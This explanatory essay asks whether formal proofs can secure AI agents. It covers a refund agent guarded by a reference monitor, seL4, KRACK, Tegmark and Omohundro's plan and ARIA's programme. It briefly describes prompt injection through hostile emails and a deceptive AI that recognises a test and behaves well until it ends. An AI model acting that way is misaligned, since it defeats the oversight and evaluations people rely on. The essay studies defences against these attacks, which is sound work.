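# Can provable security guarantees cover AI agents, from their code to the people, other AIs and companies around them?

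## What does it mean to prove that an AI agent is secure?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as email, payments or code. Proving that an agent is secure means showing mathematically that a precise description of the system obeys a precise rule, whatever an attacker with stated powers does. Engineers have applied such proofs to cryptographic protocols and operating systems for about half a century, and some researchers now want to extend them to every layer of an AI agent, from the hardware to the company that runs it. The value of a proof depends on the description, the rule and the attacker's powers.

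### The agent loop

Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop of OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model assembles a prompt containing the instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the program executes it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model writes a message to the user instead, which may come after hundreds of tool calls.

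In this loop, the model's output is only text until the surrounding program acts on it, so ordinary code can block an action before it happens. Everything the model reads, including emails from strangers, ends up in the same prompt, so the model may mistake a sentence in an email for an instruction. An attack that exploits this is called prompt injection.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents, in which the model directs its own process, from workflows, in which code fixes the path in advance. It gives customer support, including refunds, as a natural use for agents. Suppose a travel company runs a support agent that reads customer email, looks up bookings and may refund at most £200 per booking. A customer writes to ask for £80 back on a cancelled airport transfer. The model requests the booking record, and the program returns it. The model then requests an £80 refund,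 the payment tool pays it, and the model writes a reply.

### Testing and proof

The company could test this agent by writing a thousand emails, some of them hostile, and counting the refunds that break the limit. A count of zero is good evidence that the agent will keep to the limit on those emails and similar ones, but much weaker evidence that it will do so when an attacker looks for an email unlike any in the test.

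Formal verification means proving, usually with a computer checking the proof, that a system meets its specification in every case that a mathematical model of the system allows. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, contrasts this with testing, which covers only selected scenarios. Edsger Dijkstra said in 1972 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that he allowed an exception for functions with finitely many inputs, where trying them all amounts to a proof. That exception doesn't help with an agent that reads email, because nobody can try every possible email.

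In an experiment with a compression program called lean-zip, a proof held up very well for the code it covered, and testing found bugs elsewhere. Ten AI agents wrote the program and proved in Lean, a programming language and proof checker, that compressing any data under one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another AI agent attacked lean-zip by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. In about 106 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the proved code. It did find a way to crash the part that reads archive files, which nobody had proved anything about, and a memory error in Lean's runtime, the underlying code that every Lean program depends on.

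### Proving the refund limit

A specification is an exact statement of what a system must or must not do, and "at most £200 per booking" is not yet exact. If it means that no single refund may exceed £200, the agent can pay £150 ten times on one booking. Let r(b) be the total, in pounds, that the company has refunded on booking b so far. The limit becomes:

**0 ≤ r(b) ≤ 200, for every booking b.**

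The aim is to make this an invariant, a statement that is true in every state the system can reach. Put a few lines of ordinary code between the model and the payment tool (security engineers call such a checkpoint a reference monitor). When the model requests a refund of x pounds on booking b, the code pays only if x > 0 and r(b) + x ≤ 200, and it then adds x to r(b). Otherwise it refuses. The proof goes by induction over the agent's steps:

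- **Start.** Before the first refund, r(b) = 0 for every booking, so the invariant holds.
- **Step.** Suppose the invariant holds before some step. If the agent reads an email, looks up a booking, writes a reply or has a refund refused, no total changes and the invariant still holds. If the code pays x on booking b, the check has established that r(b) + x ≤ 200. Since x > 0, the new total is not negative either, and the other bookings keep their old totals.

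The invariant therefore holds after any number of steps. *The Descent of BAN*, Paulson's short memoir of work on security protocols, describes the same reasoning as looking for the first step at which something goes wrong and showing that there cannot be one. Here that step would be a payment that took some total past £200, and the code refuses exactly those payments.

The proof doesn't depend on how the AI model behaves. Even if a hostile email led the model to request £5,000, the code would still reject the request. No amount of testing the model could give as much assurance that the limit will hold. However, the proof covers only one number per booking.

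### The four parts of a guarantee

A security proof gives a conditional guarantee: *under assumptions A, system S has property P against every attacker in class C.* In *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, Murray and van Oorschot (2018) distinguish three possible meanings of "secure": withstanding the attacks that actually occur over some period, withstanding all possible attacks, or withstanding all attacks feasible for an attacker with specified powers. Proofs establish the third, but they suspect that most non-experts hear the second. In February 2018 they counted over 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4, an operating-system kernel with a famous correctness proof, alongside words like "unhackable" or "bug free". The seL4 project explained in its own FAQ that the proofs don't show this.

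**Assumptions (A).** The refund proof assumes that money can leave only through the checking code, that r(b) matches what the bank really paid, and that the check and the update happen as one indivisible step. If two requests for £150 arrive together and the code reads r(b) = 0 for both before updating it, the customer gets £300. The proof also assumes that the hardware works correctly. Murray and van Oorschot give the example of Rowhammer, an attack that changes memory cells without writing to them. Formal models usually assume that only a write can change a cell, so a theorem about the model can still be true when Rowhammer makes the real machine open to attack.

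The hardware and software that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold make up its trusted computing base. This base can be large for agents. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, has a base that includes the Python interpreter, the storage system, the host operating system and the human operator whenever that person approves something. The proof checker is also part of the trusted base. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits got the proof checker Lean to accept a nonsensical proof of the theorem. Lean's logical definition of one text-slicing function gave an empty string where the compiled code gave the full text, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction. The fault lay outside the small kernel that checks Lean's proofs. The trick needed an option that adds the compiler to the trusted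 parts, which a user could have seen by asking Lean to list the proof's axioms.

A proof's assumptions can also be useful. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* presents its list as an achievement because a reviewer can examine a few specific points instead of many thousands of lines of code. It also acknowledges that some basic assumptions about the physical world always remain, and that people have to check them by other means.

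**System (S).** The S in a theorem is a mathematical model of the system, and the model can omit part of it. In 2012, after 3.5 person-years of work, seL4's developers finished a proof that the kernel stops information from leaking between separated programs. They warned that the proof might not cover processor state that the kernel never reads. Within a month of the warning, a colleague found a leak through such state on the type of processor for which they had verified the kernel. S can also leave out part of the product, as it did with lean-zip's archive reader. In the refund proof, S includes the payment check and its record of past refunds, but not the tool that sends email.

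**Property (P).** A system can satisfy its specification and still be insecure, because the specification may leave out a property that security depends on. The best-known example is KRACK, a 2017 attack on WPA2, which then protected nearly every secured Wi-Fi network. Researchers had proved that the protocol's opening exchange keeps the encryption key secret, and KRACK works without revealing the key. The attacker replays one message of the exchange, which makes the victim's device reinstall a key it is already using and reset its packet counter. The device then encrypts new packets with the same keystream it used for old ones, which can let the attacker read them. *Modelling of 802.11 4-Way Handshake Attacks and Analysis of Security Properties* later confirmed that KRACK violates none of the properties that the Wi-Fi standard requires. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* used a model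 detailed enough to detect the attack and gave the first formal argument that the repaired protocol meets its security claims.

Writing P for an agent is harder, since the rules usually start out in English. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and call specification the bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models translated English into a formal planning language with the right meaning only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time. Better translators will not remove the whole difficulty. Byron Cook, who works on automated proof at Amazon, says in All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning* that groups of people struggle to agree on what their rules mean, and that Amazon had this problem when it defined its own access policies precisely.

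**Attackers (C).** A threat model is the list of attackers and attacks that a guarantee is meant to withstand. Paulson recalls a flaw in the Needham–Schroeder protocol, a scheme by which two parties confirm each other's identity. Alice opens a session with Charlie, who uses it to attack Bob. The traditional threat model assumed that every criminal was outside the system, but Charlie was a legitimate participant. Threat models for agents have similar limits. *PerMIT* (2026), which proves theorems about an agent's long-term memory, assumes that the attacker controls every tool output and all untrusted stored text, but not what the user types or decides. Its theorems therefore don't cover a user who is tricked into typing a harmful command. The refund proof holds even if an attacker completely controls the model, but not if an employee can edit the record of past refunds.

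### Always, probably, or unless someone solves a hard problem

The refund invariant is *unconditional* only in the sense that it has no exceptions once its assumptions hold. Other guarantees allow a stated chance of failure. Suppose the company sends a random six-digit code to the phone number on the booking and allows three guesses. An attacker who cannot see the code has a three-in-a-million chance of guessing it. This probability can be proved because the company's own system draws the code at random.

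A filter that catches 99.9% of the hostile emails in a test set looks similar but is much weaker. Even if each new email had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through, an attacker who sent a thousand would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one past the filter (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Real attackers also learn from their failures, so the measured rate may not apply to them at all. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) concludes that determined and patient attackers can always find a way past such components, and treats building strong guarantees on them as an unsolved foundational problem. Murray and van Oorschot are similarly doubtful about estimating the probability that a proof's assumptions match reality, because there is seldom enough data to check the estimate.

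Cryptographic guarantees hold unless a hard computation becomes feasible. The proof typically shows how to turn any successful attack on, say, a digital signature into a method for solving a mathematical problem that experts believe cannot feasibly be solved. That belief is part of A, and C contains only attackers with realistic computing power. *AgentKernel* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, uses signatures and assumes that attackers cannot break standard cryptography.

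Such beliefs can be wrong. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how an AI found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, though no production system was affected. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and are moving their own systems to newer standards by mid-2027. If an agent's approvals relied on an affected scheme, its security guarantee would no longer hold, even if nobody had found a mistake in a proof.

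### What the refund proof leaves out

Even if every assumption holds, the invariant is silent on most of what the company cares about:

- **Whether the customer deserved the refund.** Paying £80 for a cancelled transfer and paying £80 to a good liar are the same tool call.
- **Whether the sender owns the booking.** The check looks at a booking number and an amount.
- **The total loss.** With 10,000 bookings, an attacker could extract £2 million without breaking the limit once.
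- **What the agent writes.** It could send one traveller's itinerary to another, or promise a £500 refund that the code will then refuse.
- **Whether the agent is any use.** An agent that never pays anybody satisfies the invariant perfectly.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* that the same action can be legitimate or a violation depending on whose instruction led to it and which goal it serves. They turn this into checkable properties, such as whether a command came from an authenticated source and whether each action serves an authorised task. Someone or something still has to judge what serves the task, and handling refunds consists mostly of making that judgement. *AgentKernel*, by contrast, classes a poor decision that complies with policy as a reliability problem, outside its security guarantees. To measure usefulness, Dantas and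 colleagues favour counting only the tasks an agent completes both correctly and within the rules. They found no system that gives formally grounded guarantees for whole tasks.

An agent like this one depends on seven layers: the code and hardware it runs on, the neural network, its actions, the physical world, the other AIs it deals with, the people around it, and the company that runs it. One can look for a guarantee at each layer.

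## Who proposed proofs at every layer, and why?

The proposal to seek guarantees at every layer grew out of computer security, where engineers try to design systems that stay safe even when some parts turn hostile. Its main texts appeared in 2023 and 2024, and a British research agency has since funded work on some of the ideas.

### Boundaries and least authority

Most operating systems base a program's permissions on who started it. If you run a sorting program, it can usually delete your files, because you can. Object-capability security, which the computer scientist Mark Miller has long advocated, removes this inherited power. A program can use an object, such as a file or a payment account, only if it holds a reference to that object. It cannot forge a reference, so another program has to pass it one, and it can then pass that reference on.

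This makes it practical to follow the principle of least authority, which gives whoever carries out a request only the rights that request needs. Duettmann (2023), in *Boundaries-based security and AI safety approaches*, gives the example of a delivery service. If you hand the courier the parcel instead of giving them access to your house, you risk only the parcel. Similarly, when a customer logs in, the travel company's software could pass the refund agent a reference that can refund only that customer's booking. A dishonest customer might still talk the agent into an undeserved refund, but could no longer get it to refund the other 9,999 bookings.

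Duettmann connects this tradition with AI safety researcher Andrew Critch's definition of a boundary as an approximate causal separation between regions, either in physical space or in an abstract space such as a computer network. His examples include a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard and a firewall. Respecting a boundary means affecting what lies behind it only through channels the other side has opened, which roughly means by consent. With Miller and Christine Peterson, Duettmann recasts AI alignment as a problem of secure cooperation between people and AI systems. She also links boundaries to an early plan by David Dalrymple, who wanted powerful AI to keep important boundaries intact rather than bring about the best possible world.

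The idea is attractive because one rule seems to cover a program's memory, a person's body and a social group, but the rule applies only loosely. A programming language can prevent programs from forging references, but nothing comparable settles whether a person has really consented. A traveller who clicks "agree" after reading a misleading message has in some sense opened a channel, but may not have really consented. Duettmann leaves open how to extend Critch's definition to verbal consent and administrator logins.

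### Tegmark and Omohundro's plan

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the boldest case for proofs at every layer. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they call their plan "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities broadly at or above human level).

Tegmark and Omohundro start from proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in the 1990s. The supplier of a program attaches a proof that running it will satisfy a stated specification, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program, so the recipient doesn't have to trust the supplier. Tegmark and Omohundro want to use this with AI systems that nobody trusts. The AI may write the code and the proof, while people keep control of the specification and the proof checker. Finding a proof can mean searching an exponentially large space,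 but checking one is quick. The checker can also be short, and they point to one for the formal mathematics system Metamath that takes only 300 lines of Python. To get a harmful program past a sound checker, an AI would have to prove a falsehood, which is impossible however intelligent it is. This argument depends on the checker being sound, and Trail of Bits got a false proof past Lean.

The rest of the plan extends this check to the physical world. *Provably compliant hardware* would run only programs that had the required proof. A *provable contract*, held in secure hardware inside a device such as a drone or a DNA synthesiser, would let the device act only if the action satisfied a formal rule. A *provable meta-contract* would limit how people could create or change other contracts, for instance by specifying a voting procedure. Tegmark and Omohundro hope that networks of contracts could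 even make companies bear the costs they impose on others.

They illustrate the plan with the example of terrorists who use AI to design and release a virus. The design program would not output the virus without a proof that it was safe for humans, the chips would not run an uncertified AI, the synthesiser would not make the DNA and the drones would not take off. They also suggest simpler controls, such as chips that stop working outside a permitted area or that need a steady supply of cryptographic tokens, which a regulator could withhold to shut down an AI system.

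Nobody knows how to write "don't harm humans" as a formula, but Tegmark and Omohundro argue that work can begin with properties that are easy to specify, such as that a computer can't be accessed without valid credentials. Even that property wouldn't stop a thief from logging in with a stolen password.

They do not expect to prove much about large neural networks, which they find too messy. They predict that the powerful systems people deploy with proofs will mostly be ordinary programs, though they admit this is controversial. AI would either write these programs directly or extract them from trained networks through mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work internally. AI agents have developed differently so far, and still query a neural network at every turn of their loop.

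The claim that no other approach will work rests partly on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of a theory has a proof from that theory. Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find that way. Computers have finitely many states, and for a finite model of a computer the first conclusion is right, because checking every state would either find a reachable one that violates the property or prove that there is none. But a machine with only 1,000 bits of memory has about 10³⁰¹ possible states, so a proof can exist and still be too long for anyone to write down. Failing to find a proof therefore does not show that there is a flaw, and even if there is one, an adversary with limited computing power may not be able to find it.

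### What would need protection

In an online comment, Omohundro lists what society would have to secure against AI attacks. Software must have no security holes, cryptography must withstand mathematical attack, hardware must not leak signals to an adversary's sensors, and social mechanisms must resist manipulation. For each, he wants a formal model and a design that a specified class of adversaries provably cannot break.

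Omohundro has a good reason for extending proofs down through the layers. Engineers build each layer on a simplified model of the one below, and an attacker may be able to reach that lower layer, as in Rowhammer attacks. He says that weak models often suffice against a typical human, but that powerful AI adversaries will look for weaknesses in the model itself. He expects the proofs to end at physics, because scientists know the laws that apply at everyday energies so well that an adversary would struggle to do anything those laws don't cover. However, knowing the laws does not by itself give engineers a usable model of a drone.

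The fourth item on the list is the least developed. Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024), in *Provably Safe AI*, extend it to money, contracts, voting and government, and propose formalising the rules of social interaction. A commenter asked whether they could formalise human values in time. Omohundro answered that one could start by formalising mechanisms such as prediction markets and quadratic voting, in which each extra vote costs more than the last, so that people could be confident of getting the mechanism they had chosen. The commenter objected that this was much less ambitious and would do nothing about, for example, AI-designed bioweapons. Omohundro sees this as only a first stage, on which more ambitious ones depend.

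### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, turned the proposal into a general framework. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the 17 authors, as are the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A "guaranteed safe" system in their sense needs three things:

- **A world model**, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
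- **A safety specification**, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier**, which produces a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof that others can check, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

Without a world model, one can prove things about what a system outputs but not about what happens next. For example, a proof could show that an agent never refunds more than £200 on a booking, but proving that no customer misses a flight because of the agent's advice would take a model of flights, airports and customers.

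The guarantee can also be an upper bound on the probability of harm. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. Dalrymple and colleagues show that a policy proved safe in the model should then be safe in reality with probability at least

**(1 − ε)ⁿ.**

If ε is one in 10,000, this gives about 90% over 1,000 steps but only 37% over 10,000. Someone still has to estimate ε, and there is seldom enough data to do so, as Murray and van Oorschot noted about a proof's assumptions in general.

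For each component the framework has a scale, running from no safety to the most that anyone could hope for.

| Component | Bottom of the scale | Partway up | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none, with assumptions buried in the training data | 3: probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds |
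| Safety specification (0–7) | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated fuzzing from outside the system | 10: a sound bound on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Dalrymple and colleagues hold that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A level 8 verifier must at least establish how much of the system's possible behaviour remains unchecked after a finite run.

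The refund limit scores well on two of these scales. Anyone can read its proof, which puts the verifier at level 10, and the limit holds whatever emails arrive, so it needs hardly any world model beyond accurate payment records. But its specification, a hand-written rule for one limited property, is only at level 3. A rule that customers get refunds only when they deserve them would be a higher-level specification, but it would also need a world model that covers cancelled transfers and dishonest people. The scales measure how much safety an approach would give if it worked, not how likely it is to work, and nobody has a level 7 specification.

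The difficulty varies widely across the framework's examples. For translating a program from C into Rust, one can specify that the two versions behave equivalently and that the new one lacks certain kinds of vulnerability. For an AI that designs ways to stabilise the climate, the specification is a stable climate and a healthy ecosystem, which is still only a goal stated in English. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that one system may need strong models of its sensors and weaker ones of social life. For human behaviour, they suggest allowing for a set of possibilities instead of predicting a single one.

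### What ARIA set out to build and what it funds now

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, adopted a version of this plan with Dalrymple as programme director. *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the original thesis of ARIA's £59 million programme, proposed building a "gatekeeper", an AI that would work out the real-world consequences of another AI's possible actions. ARIA wanted the gatekeeper to provide the kind of quantitative safety guarantee that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. The agency planned to give a non-profit £18 million to develop the necessary machine learning, and to try the gatekeeper on problems such as managing energy networks and clinical trials.

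ARIA dropped the machine-learning track in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the leading AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the abilities the track was meant to develop. ARIA then cancelled its next round of physical applications too. It said faster progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. If such AI is openly available, anyone can run it without a gatekeeper, so a gatekeeper can do little to make it safe.

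Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, published a new thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme will focus on making society more resilient. The £18 million goes to tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce verified software, hardware designs and scientific models. One group of researchers is working on a common mathematical language for systems that mix software, physical processes, chance and neural networks. Others are designing a database that can reject new entries that lack a valid proof, and ways for people to inspect the specifications. Social scientists will study how those affected by a system should decide which risks are acceptable. At Oxford, Alessandro Abate leads one of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* theory projects, on the formal certification of AI agents.

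ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme is now applying its work first to cybersecurity, backing eight projects with £22 million. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. Through a rolling call, more teams can apply to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs and clearly stated threat models. Selected teams work in eight-week sprints, and the programme also pays for a separate partner to attack each system they verify. Another ARIA programme, Scaling Trust, handles most of the work on dealings between AI agents.

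Ammann cites HACMS as a precedent for the new focus. In this American military research programme, formally verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks on real systems such as a crewed helicopter. The effort needed to prove systems secure has historically grown too fast as they get bigger, but she expects AI to change that.

The original plan would have used proofs to decide what a powerful AI may do. The new one mostly uses AI to prove things about the software and hardware that everyone depends on. It still covers more than code, but the layers closest to the AI's own decisions are no longer central. Ammann also lists as an open question how much AI can help without being well aligned and reliable. Tegmark and Omohundro's answer, that nobody needs to trust the AI because a checker will catch its mistakes, works for proofs but not for specifications that an AI helps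 to write, because a proof checker cannot check whether a formula means what people intended.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for proof at every layer has four premises and a conclusion, and each of them raises questions that one can investigate separately.

| Step | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| 1. Strong adversaries will look for a weak point at every layer. | Can people be brought inside a guarantee? Do company incentives need to be covered? |
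| 2. Testing only samples the cases from which an adversary can choose. | Can proofs at some layers be combined with weaker evidence at others? |
| 3. A proof covers every case. | Does a proof about software become a proof about the world? Do guarantees survive when agents deal with other agents? |
| 4. People can obtain proofs of the properties that matter. | What can be proved about code and hardware, and about the neural network? Can an agent's actions be bounded whatever its model decides? |
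| Conclusion: safety needs proof at every layer. | How far can provable guarantees cover an AI agent? |

The second premise is the strongest. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, yet users got round its safeguards within a day. They also suggest that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without trouble probably fails less than once per million miles. That claim is too strong, because a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of such a run. With 95% confidence, the run shows only that the failure rate is below about three per million miles. Even this limit holds only while conditions stay the same, and human drivers may start to behave more aggressively around such cars. An adversary would change the conditions on purpose, and a deceptive AI could recognise the test and behave well until it was over.

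The third premise is only as strong as the model behind the proof. Proponents partly answer this by making the model deliberately broad. Omohundro points out that a proof can use a range guaranteed to contain the system's real behaviour and show that no part of that range is unsafe, so it does not have to predict exactly what the system will do.

The fourth premise was the riskiest in 2023, when experts needed years to prove even modest programs correct. In 2024 Omohundro relayed a forecast that AI would match human PhDs at theorem proving by 2026, and ARIA changed course because AI was improving faster than it had planned for. Better AI helps much more with finding proofs than with deciding what to prove. The commenter who questioned Goldhaber and Omohundro had worked on provable security in cryptography, and recalled that the field took decades to define concepts that seem much simpler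 than the safety of a society.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the weakness of testing alone, because engineers have other kinds of evidence. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory has since cut the rate to under 0.4% per decade. Engineers achieved this with calculations, safety margins and inspections, without machine-checked proofs. One researcher, commenting on Goldhaber and Omohundro's essay, said he strongly supports the research but declined to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* because he found it too enthusiastic about formal verification and too dismissive of other approaches. He challenged the paper's supporters to write a specification for a biology laboratory that blocks dangerous outcomes without also blocking the work of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who studies how to prevent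 engineered pandemics.

Goldhaber and Omohundro also make a weaker claim, that each extension of the "formally safe zone" makes an AI takeover harder. This can be true without proofs at every layer, but only if the proofs close off routes an attacker would otherwise have used, and the remaining routes are harder to use or easier to watch.

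## What can be proved about the code and hardware an agent runs on?

The refund check is only a few lines long, but it depends on a programming language's runtime, an operating system and a processor. A fault in any of these could let an attacker change the record of past refunds without going through the check. Engineers have proved more about this layer than about any other, partly because a program's code is already an exact description of it.

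### How developers proved the seL4 kernel correct

A kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls the machine's memory and decides which program may use what, so an attacker who takes over the kernel controls every program above it. The developers of seL4 kept their kernel small and wrote an *abstract specification* for it, which describes what the kernel must do in response to each request but not how. For example, a specification can allow the kernel to run any program that is ready, while the C code picks one by a particular rule. Their main theorem is that the code never does anything the specification rules out:

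**behaviours of the C code ⊆ behaviours the specification allows.**

Computer scientists call this relation refinement. To prove it, the developers defined when a state of the code, made of bytes and pointers, *matches* a state of the specification, made of mathematical sets and functions. They showed that the code and the specification start in matching states, and that whenever the code takes a step from a matching state, the specification allows a step after which the states match again. It follows by induction, as in the refund proof, that the states match after every step.

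Suppose a programmer writes the refund check in C and stores amounts in pence as 32-bit whole numbers, which wrap round to zero after 4,294,967,295. A customer has already received £150, and a hostile email leads the model to request another 4,294,962,296 pence, or nearly £43 million. The true total is far over the limit, but the machine's total wraps round to 10,000 pence, or £100, so the code approves the payment. The specification allows only a refusal, so the code's state no longer matches the specification's, and nobody can complete the refinement proof until the programmer fixes the overflow.

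Any rule that every run of the specification obeys also holds for the code, so the developers could prove security properties for the short specification instead of directly for the code. One of these properties is that a program can change data only where its capabilities permit. Capabilities are the kind of unforgeable reference that Miller advocated, and seL4 uses them to control access. The travel company could put the refund check, the payment credentials and the record of past refunds in one compartment and the agent loop in another. The kernel would then stop the agent loop from editing the record, even if an attacker took over the whole loop.

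The proof took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). The kernel has 8,700 lines of C (Kleppmann, *Prediction*, 2025), so each line of code took, on average, 23 lines of proof and roughly half a working day. By 2018 the proofs had grown to more than 500,000 lines (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, *Verification of the GCC-generated binary of the seL4 microkernel*, 2018).

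Processors run machine code, not C, so the original theorem assumed that the compiler translated the kernel's C code correctly. Sewell and colleagues removed this assumption with tools that prove the kernel's machine code does what the C code does, using a mathematical model of the ARM processor. A compiler mistake would make this check fail. The main alternative is to prove the compiler itself correct. Most of CompCert, a C compiler, has been proved correct in this way.

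### What the seL4 proof assumes

seL4 publishes its remaining assumptions, and they show where an attacker or an accident could still get round the theorem.

| Assumption | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM) are correct. | They handle entry to and exit from the kernel and direct access to hardware. |
| About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a correct state. | The induction needs a correct starting point. |
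| The assembly code manages the processor's caches and address-translation buffer correctly. | Otherwise the kernel could act on stale data. |
| The hardware works as modelled and nobody has tampered with it. | A faulty chip or a cosmic ray can change memory. |
| Only the processor and its memory-management unit access memory directly. | A device such as a network card could overwrite the kernel. |
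| The developers found every condition the kernel must meet for its own memory to behave normally. | The proof checker does not force this list to be complete. |
| The model includes every channel through which secrets can leak. | The developers know this is false, because the model leaves out timing. Only the confidentiality proof depends on it. |

The proof also assumes that logic itself is consistent and that the proof checker checked this proof correctly. The developers consider both assumptions much safer than those in the table. They regard most of the table's assumptions as unfinished work rather than a limit of the method. Other research groups have verified assembly code and low-level hardware management, and the seL4 team proved an earlier version of the start-up code correct.

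The assumption about direct memory access matters especially for AI because graphics processors, which run most large models, read and write memory directly. Their drivers are also far larger than seL4. If the travel company ran its AI model on the same machine as the refund check, it would have to verify the driver or use extra hardware to limit which memory the processor can reach. Most companies query a model over a network instead. The kernel can then protect the refund check, but the model runs on machines that the proof doesn't cover.

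### How AI has changed the cost

Proof was impractical for nearly all software when it took half a day per line of code. Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would change this, because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof a language model writes, and the model then has to try again.

Less than a year later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's model Claude wrote them in a project with Theorem, a verification company. Claude started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests and turned each test program into a theorem of roughly this form:

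**For every input of at most N bytes, the test program runs without a memory error.**

Attackers often exploit memory errors, such as writing past the end of the space set aside for some data, to take over a program. The theorem covers every input up to the size limit, whereas a fuzzer only tries millions of them. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*, the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where outside data enters a library. The proof checker Rocq verified the proofs, which total about 180 million lines and are typically around 600,000 lines each.

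Attempts at proof also exposed bugs that years of testing had missed. One bug in an image decoder appeared only with an input of almost 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory, conditions a fuzzer would rarely create. Another could have made a decompression program write outside its memory, and a third affected libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. When Claude found a bug, it could repair the code and prove the repaired version.

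The theorems cover only single-threaded programs built for RISC-V processors, with all library code built in, running in a simulated Linux environment. The refund agent's server would probably handle many requests at once, so such a proof couldn't rule out the double payment that occurs when two £150 requests arrive together. The theorems also prove little about whether a library does its job, so an image decoder that turned every photograph into a black rectangle would still satisfy them.

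Proofs are starting to extend beyond RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what Leip believes is the first published machine-checked proof covering a whole Linux program on x86, the processor family in most servers. The x86 instruction set is much harder to model than RISC-V. Like Anthropic, Leip's team works on compiled code, so the proof doesn't rely on the compiler being correct, and the method can apply to programs in any language.

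Other projects report similar savings. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes an AI translation of all 1,276 statements in a verification textbook from Rocq to Lean, with a proof that the translation is faithful. The translation took about two person-days, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool verified the protocol behind the messaging app Signal in half a day for under $500, after three specialists had needed five months for a similar task. Both cases were favourable, because the textbook's statements were already in a formal language and the Signal team could follow earlier work.

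Maintaining verified code also costs money. Quentin Ochem of the software company AdaCore proved some memory-copying code correct, but seven years later the newest version of the prover could not complete the proof, although the code had not changed. Ochem (2026) estimates in *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* that the repair was several days of tedious work, which he gave to an AI agent. If AI makes such repairs cheap, companies will have less reason to avoid updating verified software.

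Even when proofs are easier to produce, someone still has to choose what to prove. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic asked its model Claude Mythos 5 to rediscover 21 known bugs where software broke one of its own rules. The model was much better at finding violations of a stated rule than at working out the rule. When it had to infer the rules from the code, attempting informal proofs of correctness led it to eight of the bugs. When the researchers supplied the rules, it found all 21.

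According to Inc. Russia, June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who helped develop seL4 and now run a verification company, warn that letting AI write the specifications as well can create a false sense of security. The AI may also prove things about the wrong object. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a case in which an Anthropic engineer had Claude write a Lean description of the company's toolkit for building agents, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. But a theorem about the description applies to the toolkit only if the two behave alike, and someone still has to establish that. Proofs about compiled code avoid this gap, but they need a correct model of the processor and the operating system.

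### Bugs in and around verified software

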